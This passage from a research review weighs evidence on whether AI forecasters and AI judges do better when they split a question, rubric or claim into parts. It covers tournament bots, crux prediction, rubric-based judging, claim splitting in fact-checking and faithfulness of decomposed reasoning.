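The other two rows of the table show where the gain came from. The Brier score equals the calibration error minus refinement, plus a constant that depends only on how many of the events happened. With sub-questions, the stated probabilities matched the frequency of events more closely, and this better calibration lowered the score by 0.018. The forecasts were slightly worse at separating the events that happened from those that did not, and this worse refinement raised the score by 0.008. These components are noisy. Without sub-questions, Gemini 3 Pro's calibration error was 0.013 on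 all 1,499 questions, half its value on the 500.

If sub-questions mainly improve calibration, there are simpler ways to get that benefit. All the models that Bosse and colleagues tested leaned toward "yes", with average forecasts between 37% and 42%, although only 29.2% of the events happened. A lean of 10 percentage points adds at least 0.01 to the calibration error, and a forecaster who noticed it on earlier questions could correct for it without sub-questions. Removing all the calibration error would have given a Brier score of about 0.115 for the forecasts made without sub-questions and about 0.124 for those made with them. Nobody can correct forecasts perfectly in advance, but a simple adjustment might have matched or beaten the sub-questions.

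The version with sub-questions also used more research, some of it two days newer. Two days can matter here because the second round of research took place on 23 October, after the period covered by the questions had begun on 15 October. The instructions for the final forecast also differed. The extra work might have helped just as much if GPT-5 had done it on the main question.

Gemini 3 Pro combined the parts by judgment, so the result does not show that a probability calculated from the sub-forecasts would have been more accurate. It also does not help settle the dispute over multiplying the probabilities of steps in a chain. The added research may even have produced the whole gain.

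Comparing forecasts made with and without sub-questions, with equal research for each, would show whether dividing the question helped. Researchers could also test whether estimating the parts helped by adding a version in which the final model receives the research on the sub-questions but not their probabilities.

### Asking for a breakdown in the prompt

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, came closer to isolating the effect of decomposition because they changed only the instructions. They gave four models from 2024 the same 100 questions about events due that December. In the control prompt, they asked only for a probability. They added advice in 37 other prompts, and in three of these they asked for some kind of breakdown. In a second study, they tested longer prompts on the same models and two early reasoning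 models, o1 and o1-mini. The models received no research, and each wrote its reasoning and forecast in a single response.

| Prompt | Change in Brier score from the control |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | −0.011 |
| Time decomposition | −0.008 |
| Event decomposition | +0.007 |
| Fermi estimate | +0.008 |
| Conditional odds (second study) | +0.023 |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |

The margin of error is about ±0.011. Only the last two changes were statistically significant after correction for the number of prompts, and both made the forecasts worse. An improvement as large as the 0.009 in Bosse and colleagues' experiment falls outside the margin for event decomposition and Fermi estimates, but within it for time decomposition.

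The step-by-step reasoning prompt is a better comparison than the control, which let a model answer without writing anything else. Like the breakdown prompts, it made the models write at length, but it did not tell them to divide the question. The models did slightly better with it than with any of the three breakdown prompts. The researchers did not test those differences, which are small enough that chance could explain them. Still, the results give no evidence that dividing a question adds anything to ordinary reasoning.

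The failure of the conditional-odds prompt is more informative, because the prompt resembles conditional decomposition and a superforecaster wrote it. It told the model to:

- give the odds of the event;
- think of two or three other statements that would make the event more or less likely if they were true;
- give new odds for the event, assuming each statement in turn to be true;
- settle on final odds, all things considered.

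This prompt leaves out most of the probabilities the formula needs. For the exotic-animal magazine, it would ask only for the 0.8 chance of survival if a large publisher buys it. It would not ask how likely the purchase is, or how likely survival is without it, so the model's forecast could drift toward the 0.8 it has just written down. Forecasts made with this prompt averaged 50%, while the models' averages across all the prompts in the second study were between 41.5% and 44.8%. The models would be expected to give higher forecasts if they mostly came up with helpful developments and gave them too much weight, but the averages alone can't prove that they did.

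Several of these prompts also moved the models' forecasts further from 50%. The average distance was 13.4 percentage points with the control prompt, 16.7 with event decomposition, 17.2 with the Fermi prompt and 19.9 with Bayesian reasoning, which means revising a starting probability based on evidence. Forecasts further from 50% score worse unless the forecaster also knows more. This can't fully explain the differences in score, because step-by-step reasoning moved forecasts as far from 50% as the Fermi prompt did and scored better.

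These models knew little about the events they were forecasting. Their training had ended months earlier, they could not search, and their average Brier scores in the first study were between 0.208 and 0.227, only somewhat better than the 0.25 a forecaster gets by answering 50% every time. A model that knows almost nothing recent about an event is unlikely to know much about its parts. People had the same difficulty estimating the circulation of *TV Guide*, where the parts were no easier to estimate than the whole. The results are therefore evidence against asking an uninformed model for a breakdown, but much weaker evidence against asking a current system that can look up each part.

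### What tournament bots do

Current systems do search, and Metaculus's tournaments show which designs do well. Metaculus enters its own bots, which use different models but nearly the same prompt. The instructions are to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each outcome, and then to give a probability. The model considers several aspects of the question but never estimates a component, so this is a structured holistic forecast.

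That simple design used to be hard to beat. One of Metaculus's bots won the tournament in the first quarter of 2025. In spring 2026, for the first time, none of its bots finished in the top ten. The winner, GreeneiBot2, runs several news and web searches in parallel and combines the forecasts from repeated runs. Metaculus does not mention sub-questions in its summary of the bot's design, and it does not claim that any particular feature explains the win.

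In a survey, Metaculus asked bot makers whether their bots wrote and researched sub-questions, and compared the answers with tournament scores. Among 41 bots, those that did tended to score a little higher, with a correlation of 0.24. This could easily be chance (p = 0.129), and with so few bots the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.07 to 0.51. Scores had a correlation of 0.34 with checking similar questions or prediction markets, and 0.32 with hours spent on development. None of the 33 features Metaculus examined was statistically significant after it corrected for the number of features tested.

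Even a firm correlation between sub-questions and accuracy would not show that the sub-questions improved the forecasts, because a developer with more time may also add better searches and a more expensive model. Metaculus itself treats the survey as a source of hypotheses. Developers also can't count on combining more forecasts to make up for a weak method. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, and Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Two Heads Are Better Than One* that adding more models to a combined forecast did not consistently improve it.

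### Do models know which questions matter?

A breakdown can also fail because the model chooses sub-questions that have little to do with the answer. Two studies from autumn 2026 tested this choice, and both use the word *crux* for a sub-question whose answer could change the conclusion.

Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, tested whether a model can predict which questions its own forecasts will disagree about. They used 59 games from March Madness, the American college basketball tournament. For each team, an AI agent wrote three scouting reports from different points of view. A small model, GPT-5.4 nano, then forecast each game nine times, reading a different pair of reports each time. The same model compared every pair of forecasts and identified facts on which the two disagreed. Separately, it read all the reports and predicted those disagreements.

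The questions the model generated had little in common with the actual disagreements. For example, before the game between Iowa State and Kentucky, the model generated a question about whether free throws would be decisive. One of the actual disagreements was about how many turnovers Iowa State had forced in an earlier game.

To measure the overlap, the researchers drew 25 questions from each list, grouped those that asked the same thing, and counted the groups containing questions from both lists. Some mismatch is inevitable because a question that resembles no other forms its own group, so they also shuffled the labels showing which list each question came from and counted again.

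| Forecasts | Groups with questions from both lists | After shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 59 basketball games | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| 15 Metaculus events | 39.9% | 70.9% |

The result was below the shuffled figure for 55 of the 59 games and 13 of the 15 events, which means that the predicted questions and the actual disagreements tended to fall into separate groups.

The difference arose partly because the actual disagreements more often involved a specific number. When the researchers told the model to be equally specific, the gap for the games shrank by about a third, from 24.7 to 16.4 percentage points, but only because the shuffled figure fell. The overlap itself stayed at about 17%. Reading a single finished forecast helped more. Questions taken from one forecast overlapped with the disagreements among the others by 18.8%, compared with 25.1% after shuffling.

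A system that writes its sub-questions before doing any research may spend its effort on points that all its forecasts would treat the same way, and miss the ones that would change its answer. A developer could instead have the system make several forecasts of the whole question, find where they disagree, and research those points.

Reber and colleagues did not score any forecasts, so it is unknown whether that would improve accuracy. They gave every question equal weight, so the disagreements that the model missed might hardly affect the probability. They also point out that only a study with human participants could show whether such questions help people forecast better. Looking for disagreements among forecasts can also miss important facts. If all nine forecasts contain the same mistake about a team's injured star, the injury will never appear as a disagreement, although it would be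 the most valuable thing to look up. A good sub-question chosen in advance might expose this kind of shared error.

The Metaculus half of the study is also a hard test, because the model that predicted the disagreements was given only the text of the question, while the forecasts drew on web searches. For a question about the possible bankruptcy of Frontier Airlines, the model predicted disagreement about whether the company would keep enough cash. The forecasts actually differed over things found online, such as the restructuring of a rival, Spirit Airlines. In the experiment by Bosse and colleagues, the agent that wrote the sub-questions was of a type that could search the web, so it may have chosen better sub-questions.

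### How far the answers move a market

*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) judged sub-questions by their effect on prediction markets, where the price of a bet reflects the probability traders give to an event. For each of 293 questions from the market Polymarket, eight models read the same news articles and proposed a sub-question that should be answered within a given 30-day period. Another model then worked out when the answer had become known, and the researchers compared the average market price in the 24 hours before that moment with the average in the 24 hours after.

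They measured the change in bits, a unit of information. The last column converts each average score into the equivalent change in probability for an event that starts at 50%.

| Source of the sub-question | Average score in bits | Equivalent move from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, the best model | 0.016 | to 57% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest model | 0.009 | to 55% or 56% |
| A moment chosen at random | 0.007 | to 55% |
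| The best moment, chosen with hindsight | 0.129 | to 71% |

Prices move all the time, so even a random moment earns some credit. Of the eight models, only Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 did significantly better than that. The best model scored much closer to chance than to the hindsight figure, though that figure is not a realistic target because many large moves come from events no one could have foreseen. More capable models wrote better sub-questions (the correlation between this score and a general index of ability was 0.90), so current systems may well do better.

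Small differences in the wording of a sub-question had large effects on its score. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, one market was on whether any of the jewels would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 generated a sub-question about whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek V3.1 generated one about whether a suspect would be both arrested and charged. The police arrested two people on 25 October, and the price moved sharply, so Claude's question scored 0.135 bits. The formal charges came four days later, when traders had already taken the news into account, and DeepSeek's question scored 0.002 bits.

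Dai and colleagues also tested whether the sub-questions help a forecaster. They told three smaller models how each of Claude Opus 4.6's sub-questions had turned out, and the models' average Brier score on the main questions improved from 0.198 to 0.176. A real forecaster could not have known these outcomes on the forecast date, but the researchers deliberately provided them to measure how much knowing them helps.

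The result therefore shows how much it helps to know the answer to a sub-question, rather than how much it helps to break a question down. By comparison, the gain in Bosse and colleagues' experiment looks rather large. It was about 40% as big as the gain from a known answer, even though the final model received only forecasts of the sub-questions and the research behind them. The comparison is rough, because the two experiments used different questions and models, and Bosse and colleagues supplied several sub-questions instead of one. But it adds to the suspicion that much of the gain in their experiment came from fresh research.

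### When a formula can change a forecast

For a stricter form of decomposition, a developer could ask a model for the separate probabilities and combine them with the formula for conditional decomposition. This changes the forecast only if the model's probabilities are inconsistent. Suppose a model gives the purchase a 0.3 chance, and gives the magazine a 0.8 chance of surviving with the purchase and a 0.4 chance without it. The formula then puts the magazine's chance of survival at 0.52. If the model also answers 0.52 when asked directly, the forecast stays the same. If it answers 0.60, the two methods disagree and at least one of the four numbers must be wrong.

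That makes consistency a useful check, since it can be done before the outcome is known, but it does not show which number to trust. Consistency and accuracy were not closely related in the people Wright and colleagues studied, and a model could likewise give perfectly consistent probabilities that are all too high. The market prices in Dai and colleagues' data were consistent over time. At every level of probability, prices after a sub-question was answered were on average within one percentage point of the prices before it. Individual answers moved the price, but they did not systematically surprise traders in one direction.

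Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in about late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute found that the AI models of the time did significantly worse on questions about conditional probabilities than on ordinary questions, apparently because they did not fully grasp what the condition meant. Experts told Alexander that they expected steady improvement but that AI was probably still worse than the top superforecasters at such questions. If so, breaking a forecast into conditional questions would replace a judgment that these systems make very well with several that they make less well.

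Some people hope to have an AI judge many more combinations of factors. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a person to judge but manageable for an AI. At least one company already tries something like this, but Alexander reports that there are no studies of how well it works. Many combinations would be so unusual that the model would have little evidence about them, and averaging would not remove any bias that the judgments share.

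The Forecasting Research Institute plans to study conditional and causal forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from a saved position. By changing one decision and running the game many times, they can observe how often each outcome follows. The same method could test decomposition, because it would provide a true probability for each sub-question as well as for the main question. Researchers could then see whether a poor forecast came from choosing the wrong sub-questions, misjudging their probabilities or combining them incorrectly.

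## Tests of AI judging texts and answers, whole or in parts

Researchers can check a forecast against what happened, but they have no such outcome for checking a rating of an essay or a conference talk. When they compare one overall rating with ratings on separate criteria, they therefore often measure whether raters agree with each other. Raters who make the same mistake also agree, so agreement doesn't show that their ratings are accurate.

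### Human raters

The US National Institutes of Health refused to have reviewers rate grant proposals on separate criteria, saying nobody had compared this method with overall ratings on scientific material. Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes (2006), in *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations*, made that comparison at scientific conventions. Participants gave each talk either one overall rating or a rating on each of five criteria. Raters who used the five criteria agreed with each other more in four of the six sessions, and three of those differences were statistically significant. In a second experiment, on posters, raters who used separate criteria also agreed more, but the difference was not statistically significant.

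The theory of random error predicts this, because unrelated errors in the five ratings partly offset each other. But if everyone in the audience gives confident speakers higher marks on all five criteria, their ratings will agree closely and still be too high for a confident speaker with weak data.

*Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments* (Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues, 2010) compared people's ratings of colleges with their own choices between pairs of colleges. The sum of separate ratings of four characteristics matched those choices better than overall ratings did when there were 10 colleges, but not when there were 60. The summed ratings also followed the four characteristics more closely, but this is less impressive because a total of four such ratings can hardly depend on anything else.

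People preferred to give overall ratings in all three of the 2010 experiments, possibly because overall ratings make it easier to let appealing but illegitimate considerations, such as a job applicant's looks, influence them. The third experiment, on job applicants, gave this explanation some support. Separate ratings generally distinguished more sharply between the most and least relevant characteristics.

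A study of job ratings shows that raters can agree more without their ratings moving closer to an outside standard. In the study, 115 workers rated the requirements of their own jobs twice on 13 scales. According to the abstract, reprinted in Alpha Architect's *A comparison of holistic and decomposed judgment strategies in job analyses* (2013), workers agreed with each other more when a formula combined their separate ratings than when they made overall judgments. But the two methods were equally stable over time and equally close to the ratings of supervisors and professional job analysts.

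### AI judges that agree with each other

Developers now use language models to judge other models' answers, to compare those models and to train them. They often give the judge a *rubric*, or list of criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds. With a holistic rubric, the judge gives one overall judgment; with an analytic rubric, it scores each of several dimensions; and with an atomic rubric, it answers only yes-or-no questions.

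AI judges can agree almost perfectly on rankings when they answer yes-or-no questions instead of giving overall scores. In *Prosa*, Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had three AI judges rank 16 models on 1,000 conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. The two judges that differed most gave the same rank to 7 of the 16 models when they used overall scores, and to 14 when they answered about 13 yes-or-no questions per conversation. After the researchers removed a third of the questions as uninformative or unreliable, all three judges produced the same ranking.

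This result is less striking than it sounds. The rankings based on overall scores already had an average correlation of 0.986, so most of the disagreements were swaps between models ranked close together. GPT-5.2, one of the ranked models, also wrote the questions that all three judges used, so any bias in those questions would affect all three. One of the filters removed questions that the two highest-scoring models failed and the lowest-scoring one passed. Some of those questions were probably faulty, but others may have been evidence against the ranking.

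Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether greater agreement among AI judges brings their ratings closer to people's. An AI editor split each rubric into sub-criteria, and five AI judges applied them to a sample of texts. The editor then rewrote the sub-criteria on which the judges disagreed most, without seeing any human ratings. For a set of news summaries, agreement among the judges rose from 0.58 to 0.65, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

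To compare the judges with human experts, Han and Kim used *Kendall's tau*, a measure of how consistently two sets of scores put pairs of texts in the same order. It is 1 if the order always matches, 0 if there is no relation, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. The judges' agreement with the experts was 0.50 before the changes and 0.49 after, a difference well within the margin of error. When the editor rewrote randomly chosen sub-criteria instead, the judges agreed with each other no more than before, but their agreement with the experts was slightly higher, at 0.52. On medical conversations and casual dialogue, clarifying the rubric did not clearly improve either kind of agreement.

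This is likely because an unclear criterion can be read in several ways, and the editor has no information about which one the experts meant. If it uses a different one, all five judges follow that reading. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find the unclear criteria, and a few human ratings to decide what they should mean.

They also tested a rubric that listed the sub-criteria without clarifying them and still asked for one score. It did not improve agreement with people on any of the three sets. AI judges can also misapply a single yes-or-no criterion. One criterion for medical chatbots is met only if the answer asks the user no follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that an answer failed this criterion, but then marked it as met.

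AI models share errors when they judge texts, as they do when they estimate quantities. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language models with Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for the permitted answers. On all seven sets of texts with graded criteria, the AI judges agreed with each other more than with people. When Jev was wrong but very confident, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent. The main conclusions were the same whether the language models judged one criterion at a time or were given the whole rubric. A panel of such judges may therefore look reliable but add little to a single judge's verdict.

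### Splitting the answer or the reference

Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, measured AI judges against fixed labels. The judges had to decide whether a reference text supported an answer fully, partly or not at all. An answer that was correct but left out part of the reference counted as partly supported. Zhang compared four sets of instructions, each of which the judge carried out in a single response:

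- **Split the answer:** list the claims in the answer and check each against the reference.
- **Holistic rubric:** consider correctness, completeness and unsupported detail without listing claims.
- **Split the reference:** list the claims in the reference and check whether the answer covers each one.
- **Split both:** make and check both lists.

The tests used 200 questions from each of three collections, with two answers per question. One answer was an exact copy of the reference answer. For ASQA, a collection of ambiguous questions, and QAMPARI, whose questions have lists as answers, the other answer contained only half of the required content. For TruthfulQA, the other answer was wrong, typically a common misconception. The table gives the average accuracy of the three judges tested with all four methods: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite.

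| Method | ASQA | QAMPARI | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the answer | 63.1% | 95.2% | 97.2% |
| Holistic rubric | 75.6% | 99.4% | 95.6% |
| Split the reference | 92.5% | 99.6% | 97.1% |
| Split both | 81.9% | 98.8% | 97.6% |

On ASQA, judges were 7 to 16 percentage points less accurate when they split the answer than when they used the holistic rubric, depending on the judge. When the same judges read the same material but split the reference, they were 12 to 21 points more accurate than with the rubric and used 28% to 29% more text.

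An ASQA question about the 13th Amendment to the US Constitution shows why. The reference covered both the amendment's passage and its ratification, but the incomplete answer gave only the date of ratification, December 6, 1865. A judge that splits this answer gets one claim, which the reference confirms, so it can conclude that the answer is fully supported. If the judge splits the reference instead, it gets at least two claims, and the answer covers only one of them. GPT-4.1 recognized 16% of the incomplete ASQA answers when it split the answer, 46.5% with the holistic rubric, and 87% when it split the reference.

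Splitting only the reference has the opposite problem, because the judge may miss false claims added to the answer. Suppose an answer covers both events but wrongly adds that Texas was the first state to ratify the amendment. The judge can match every part of the reference to the answer without examining the false addition. Zhang's main tests did not include complete answers with a false claim added, so they could not reveal this weakness.

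On TruthfulQA, judging an answer claim by claim was at least as accurate as using the holistic rubric for all four judges tested with both methods, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, and significantly more accurate for two of them. The wrong answers in this dataset contradict the reference, and checking each claim is a good way to find a contradiction.

The instructions may explain part of the ASQA result, because the holistic rubric mentioned completeness and the instructions for splitting the answer did not. Zhang also tested splitting instructions that mentioned completeness, using 50 ASQA answers. With these, Claude Opus 4.6 still got only 78% right, compared with 88% to 94% for different wordings of the holistic rubric.

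A more serious limitation is that Zhang created the incomplete answers by removing half the expected content. Splitting the reference is almost exactly a test for missing content, so it was bound to do well. Zhang also labelled 60 of the answers by hand, using a looser standard, and counted nine of the incomplete ASQA answers, including the one about the 13th Amendment, as fully supported because everything in them was correct.

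Under the looser labels, the order of the first two methods reversed. Depending on the judge, splitting the answer got 54 or 55 of the 60 right, the holistic rubric got 52 or 53, and splitting the reference got 50 to 52. These differences are tiny and depend on one person's labels, but they show that someone has to decide whether "supported" means correct or complete before choosing a method.

The standard also matters in practice. When Zhang had AI models write new answers to ASQA questions, judges that split the reference accepted only 16% to 38% of the full answers. Many of the rejected answers may have left something out, but a user who only wanted a correct answer would find these judges far too strict.

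### Splitting claims to check facts

Fact-checking systems often have no reference answer. They split a text into claims, search for evidence on each, and combine the verdicts. *CREDENCE* (2026) argues for splitting because an AI that judges a whole claim may let strong evidence for two parts outweigh evidence against a third. Judging the third part separately makes the error easier to notice.

Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, tested several AI checkers on statements from Wikipedia and answers from ChatGPT. Splitting the texts made the checkers more accurate in some cases and less accurate in others. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on supported and unsupported texts, so guessing scores 50%. The last two columns show results for two published splitting methods.

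| Texts and checker | Not split | Fewer claims | More claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.9% |
| Wikipedia, MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT, MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT, GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 57.9% |

"Fewer claims" means about three per Wikipedia statement and five per ChatGPT answer, and "more claims" means about four and nine. The largest gain in the table is about two points, and the largest loss is about nine. Hu and colleagues concluded that splitting mostly helps weaker checkers, which are much more accurate on simple claims than on complex ones. A stronger checker can already handle the whole text, so simpler claims help it little, and any mistakes in the splitting still make it less accurate.

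Each extra claim to check is also another chance for a mistake. If a text passes only when all its claims pass, small error rates compound. Hu and colleagues used a less strict rule, a type of average that low scores pull down strongly, but the method that produced the most claims still usually did worst.

Splitting can also change or remove meaning. One method split a passage about the Sukhoi Su-57 fighter into claims, including "One factor is its performance in combat situations." Readers can't tell what the factor affects without the previous sentence, which said that the aircraft's success depended on several factors. In other cases, splitting left out causes and comparisons, or broke simple facts into repetitive fragments.

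Much of the lost accuracy seems to come from errors in splitting the text. When GPT-4o looked for such errors and revised the claims, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the more finely split ChatGPT answers rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above its accuracy on the unsplit text. The revision used extra computation, which the unsplit version did not get.

The evidence also has to match the parts. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting claims improved results on one dataset by 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 1, when each sub-claim came with its own evidence. When each sub-claim came with the evidence for the whole claim instead, splitting made almost no difference on that dataset and lowered results by 0.07 on another. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) reports that splitting claims about numbers into yes-or-no questions also made verdicts worse, mainly because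 some questions distracted the model from the central point.

Splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy in *MiniCheck* (2024), but it cost two to four times as much as not splitting.

### Choosing criteria and combining them

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest result in favour of separate criteria. An AI judge picked the better of two answers, either directly or by counting how many criteria each satisfied. The table shows how often GPT-4o picked correctly on JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions in subjects such as mathematics and coding, and on PPE, a collection of people's choices between chatbot answers.

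| Method | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| No written criteria | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Criteria written from the question alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Criteria written after reading sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| Refined criteria, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% |
| Refined criteria, adjusted weights | 73.3% | 73.7% |

Criteria written from the question alone were worse than none, because they were often too general or irrelevant. The refined method began with criteria that an AI wrote after reading eight sample answers. If more than two of the samples satisfied a criterion, the AI split it into more specific ones, since a criterion that most answers meet does little to distinguish better answers from worse ones. The method also removed overlapping criteria and those that favoured a weak model's answers over a strong model's. The average number of criteria rose from about 7 to 20.

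The adjusted weights prevent double counting. If all criteria are equally informative and every pair of errors has a correlation of r, then m criteria are worth only

m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. Twenty criteria with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about seven independent criteria, but with a correlation of 0.5 they are worth fewer than two. So splitting "clear writing" into ten similar questions adds little information, and if all the questions count equally, it gives clarity ten times the weight.

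The comparison with direct judgment was not entirely fair. The refined method used far more computation and drew on sample answers that the direct judge was not given. Half of these samples came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model than GPT-4o, and on a mathematics question they might have contained the correct solution. A fairer test would provide the same samples to a judge that gives one overall verdict.

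In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) found that how a judge combines the criteria also matters, both for student essays and for answers that had to follow instructions. In the instruction-following test, people and AI judges gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5 and answered yes-or-no questions about each requirement. The score by parts was the share of questions answered "yes".

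That share gives every requirement the same weight, but people may not. If a user asks for a summary that is accurate, in French, about 100 words long and titled, an answer in English can meet three of the four requirements and still be useless to someone who reads only French. The same experts gave both kinds of rating, yet Kendall's tau between their overall scores and their scores by parts was only 0.53. Different weights may explain part of the disagreement, and random error probably explains some too.

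For essays, Huynh and colleagues used a stricter rule to compare scores by parts with overall scores. One essay beat another only if it was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Suppose essay A scores 5, 5, 5 and 3, and essay B scores 2, 2, 2 and 4. Most teachers would prefer A, and A has the higher average, but this rule ranks neither above the other. The researchers chose it because they did not know how the original graders had weighted the criteria. They describe the result as a lower bound on agreement, since disagreement on a single criterion can change the outcome.

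Scoring criteria separately did not consistently bring AI judges' scores closer to people's. On one set of argumentative essays, GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.44 for overall scores and between 0.36 and 0.50 for individual criteria. On two other sets, agreement was higher for overall scores than for any single criterion. These comparisons are rough because each criterion has its own human scores, and people may agree more easily about some criteria than others.

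### Keeping judgments apart

Huynh and colleagues' clearest result is about whether the AI answered its questions together or one at a time. The table shows the AI's agreement with people on the instruction-following task.

| AI's task | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Yes-or-no questions, each asked separately | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| The same questions, all asked together | 0.17 | 0.17 |

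The first row compares the AI's overall scores with people's overall scores. The other two rows compare its answers about the requirements with people's answers to the same questions, so the difference between those two rows comes from whether the questions were asked together or separately. When a model answered all the questions in one response, it strongly favoured "yes". A model that has just approved one part of an answer may be inclined to approve the next, and asking each question separately prevents this.

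In these tests, a judge answering one question could still read the whole text. A more radical approach, called *factored cognition*, divides a task into pieces that people or AI models complete without seeing the rest. Its proponents hope that each piece will be easy to check, even when the whole task is too long or difficult for one person to assess.

The research organization Ought (2020) tested judging in parts with arguments about film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a review, wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and built an argument for the claim from smaller claims and short quotations. Another expert added quotations that cast doubt on it. Each judge then saw only one step of the argument, such as whether some quotations supported a smaller claim. The system accepted the main claim only if the judges considered every step likely to be valid.

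The experiment used 49 arguments, about half of them for false claims. Without evidence, judges did no better than chance. With the full arguments, the system classified 69% of the claims correctly, but only after Ought had used the same 49 arguments to look for the best way to combine the judges' answers. Judges disagreed widely about individual steps, so the result depended heavily on how Ought combined their answers. Three other reasonable settings gave 67%, 59% and 55%.

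Many of the mistakes came from missing context. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations, which called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", seemed to fit. The rest of the review made clear that the characters were older (one had graduated from college, for example), but no short quotation showed this well. In another review, a paragraph was favourable as a whole although no single sentence in it was favourable on its own. Judges who see one sentence at a time cannot recognize that kind of evidence.

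In later work, AI models did the whole process. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues used an early version of Claude to answer 1,200 multiple-choice questions, such as whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members. The model listed sub-questions, such as how many members each band had, and answered each in a separate conversation that did not include the original question. It could add further sub-questions based on those answers. It then answered the original question using all the sub-questions and their answers.

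The researchers tested whether this made the model's reasoning more *faithful*, meaning that the written steps reflect how the model actually reached its answer. They measured how much accuracy fell when the prompt pushed the model towards a wrong answer, for example through a user's suggestion. They also inserted mistakes into the written reasoning to see how often the final answer changed.

| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy lost to a misleading prompt | Answers changed by inserted mistakes |
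|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 86.0% | 11.3 points | 9.6% |
| Sub-questions answered together | 85.6% | 16.0 points | 28.7% |
| Sub-questions answered separately | 81.8% | 3.6 points | 33.6% |

Answering the sub-questions in separate conversations made the model much harder to mislead, because a suggestion attached to the original question did not reach the sub-questions. This method was about four points less accurate than ordinary reasoning, but it was probably more accurate when the prompt was misleading. Subtracting the accuracy each method lost to misleading prompts gives about 78% for separate conversations and about 75% for ordinary reasoning.

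The behavior measured in the last column of the table has a benefit and a drawback. A model that changes its answer when someone alters its reasoning is using that reasoning, so a person who checks the steps learns something about the answer. But such a model will also follow its own mistakes. With ordinary reasoning, the model often reached the same answer despite an inserted mistake, which protected its accuracy but made its reasoning a worse explanation of the answer.

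Radhakrishnan and colleagues changed both the structure of the reasoning and what the model could see at each step. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of what the model could see. They split the work on each mathematics problem into several stages, each a separate call to the same model. The model gemma-3-12B solved 15.0% of the problems when each stage received only the previous stage's output, and 55.5% when each stage also received the original problem. It solved 79.5% when it worked through each problem in a single call.

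The loss occurred because one stage left out information that later stages needed. Suppose Ann has twice as many apples as Bob, and they have 30 between them. If the first stage passes on only the total and the question of how many Ann has, no later stage can find the answer. In a three-stage version, Bu and colleagues told the first stage to pass on the relationships between the quantities as well as the quantities. The loss from hiding the problem from gemma-3-12B then fell from 36.5 points to 7.0.

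Some newer models have the same difficulty. Gemma-4-12B solved 86.5% of the problems in one call, 45.0% when later stages were not given the problem, and 82.0% when they were. All 21 models in the study had 24 billion parameters or fewer, so the losses may be smaller for the strongest current systems. Mathematics problems are also unusually sensitive to missing information, since losing one relationship can make the answer impossible to find.

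These experiments suggest hiding an AI judge's other verdicts from it while still showing it the text it needs to understand the question, as Huynh and colleagues did by asking questions separately. The exception is text that could mislead the judge. With Radhakrishnan and colleagues' misleading prompts, hiding the original question protected the judge.

Valid parts can also combine into a wrong answer. *Rethinking Decomposition* (2026) examined AI systems that turn ordinary questions into database queries. Human reviewers judged 96.9% of 258 sub-questions valid, but some final queries still failed because combining the parts changed the overall meaning. Some of the other failures involved only format, such as an extra column in the result.

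*Optimizing Query Decomposition for Reliable Validation* (2026) calculates how to divide a query by estimating how reliably a particular judge can check each piece, given the piece's complexity and the amount of context the judge has to take in. Smaller pieces are easier to check, but every split adds another judgment and may separate facts that belong together. The best division therefore depends on the judge, just as splitting claims in fact-checking tended to help weak checkers and hurt strong ones.
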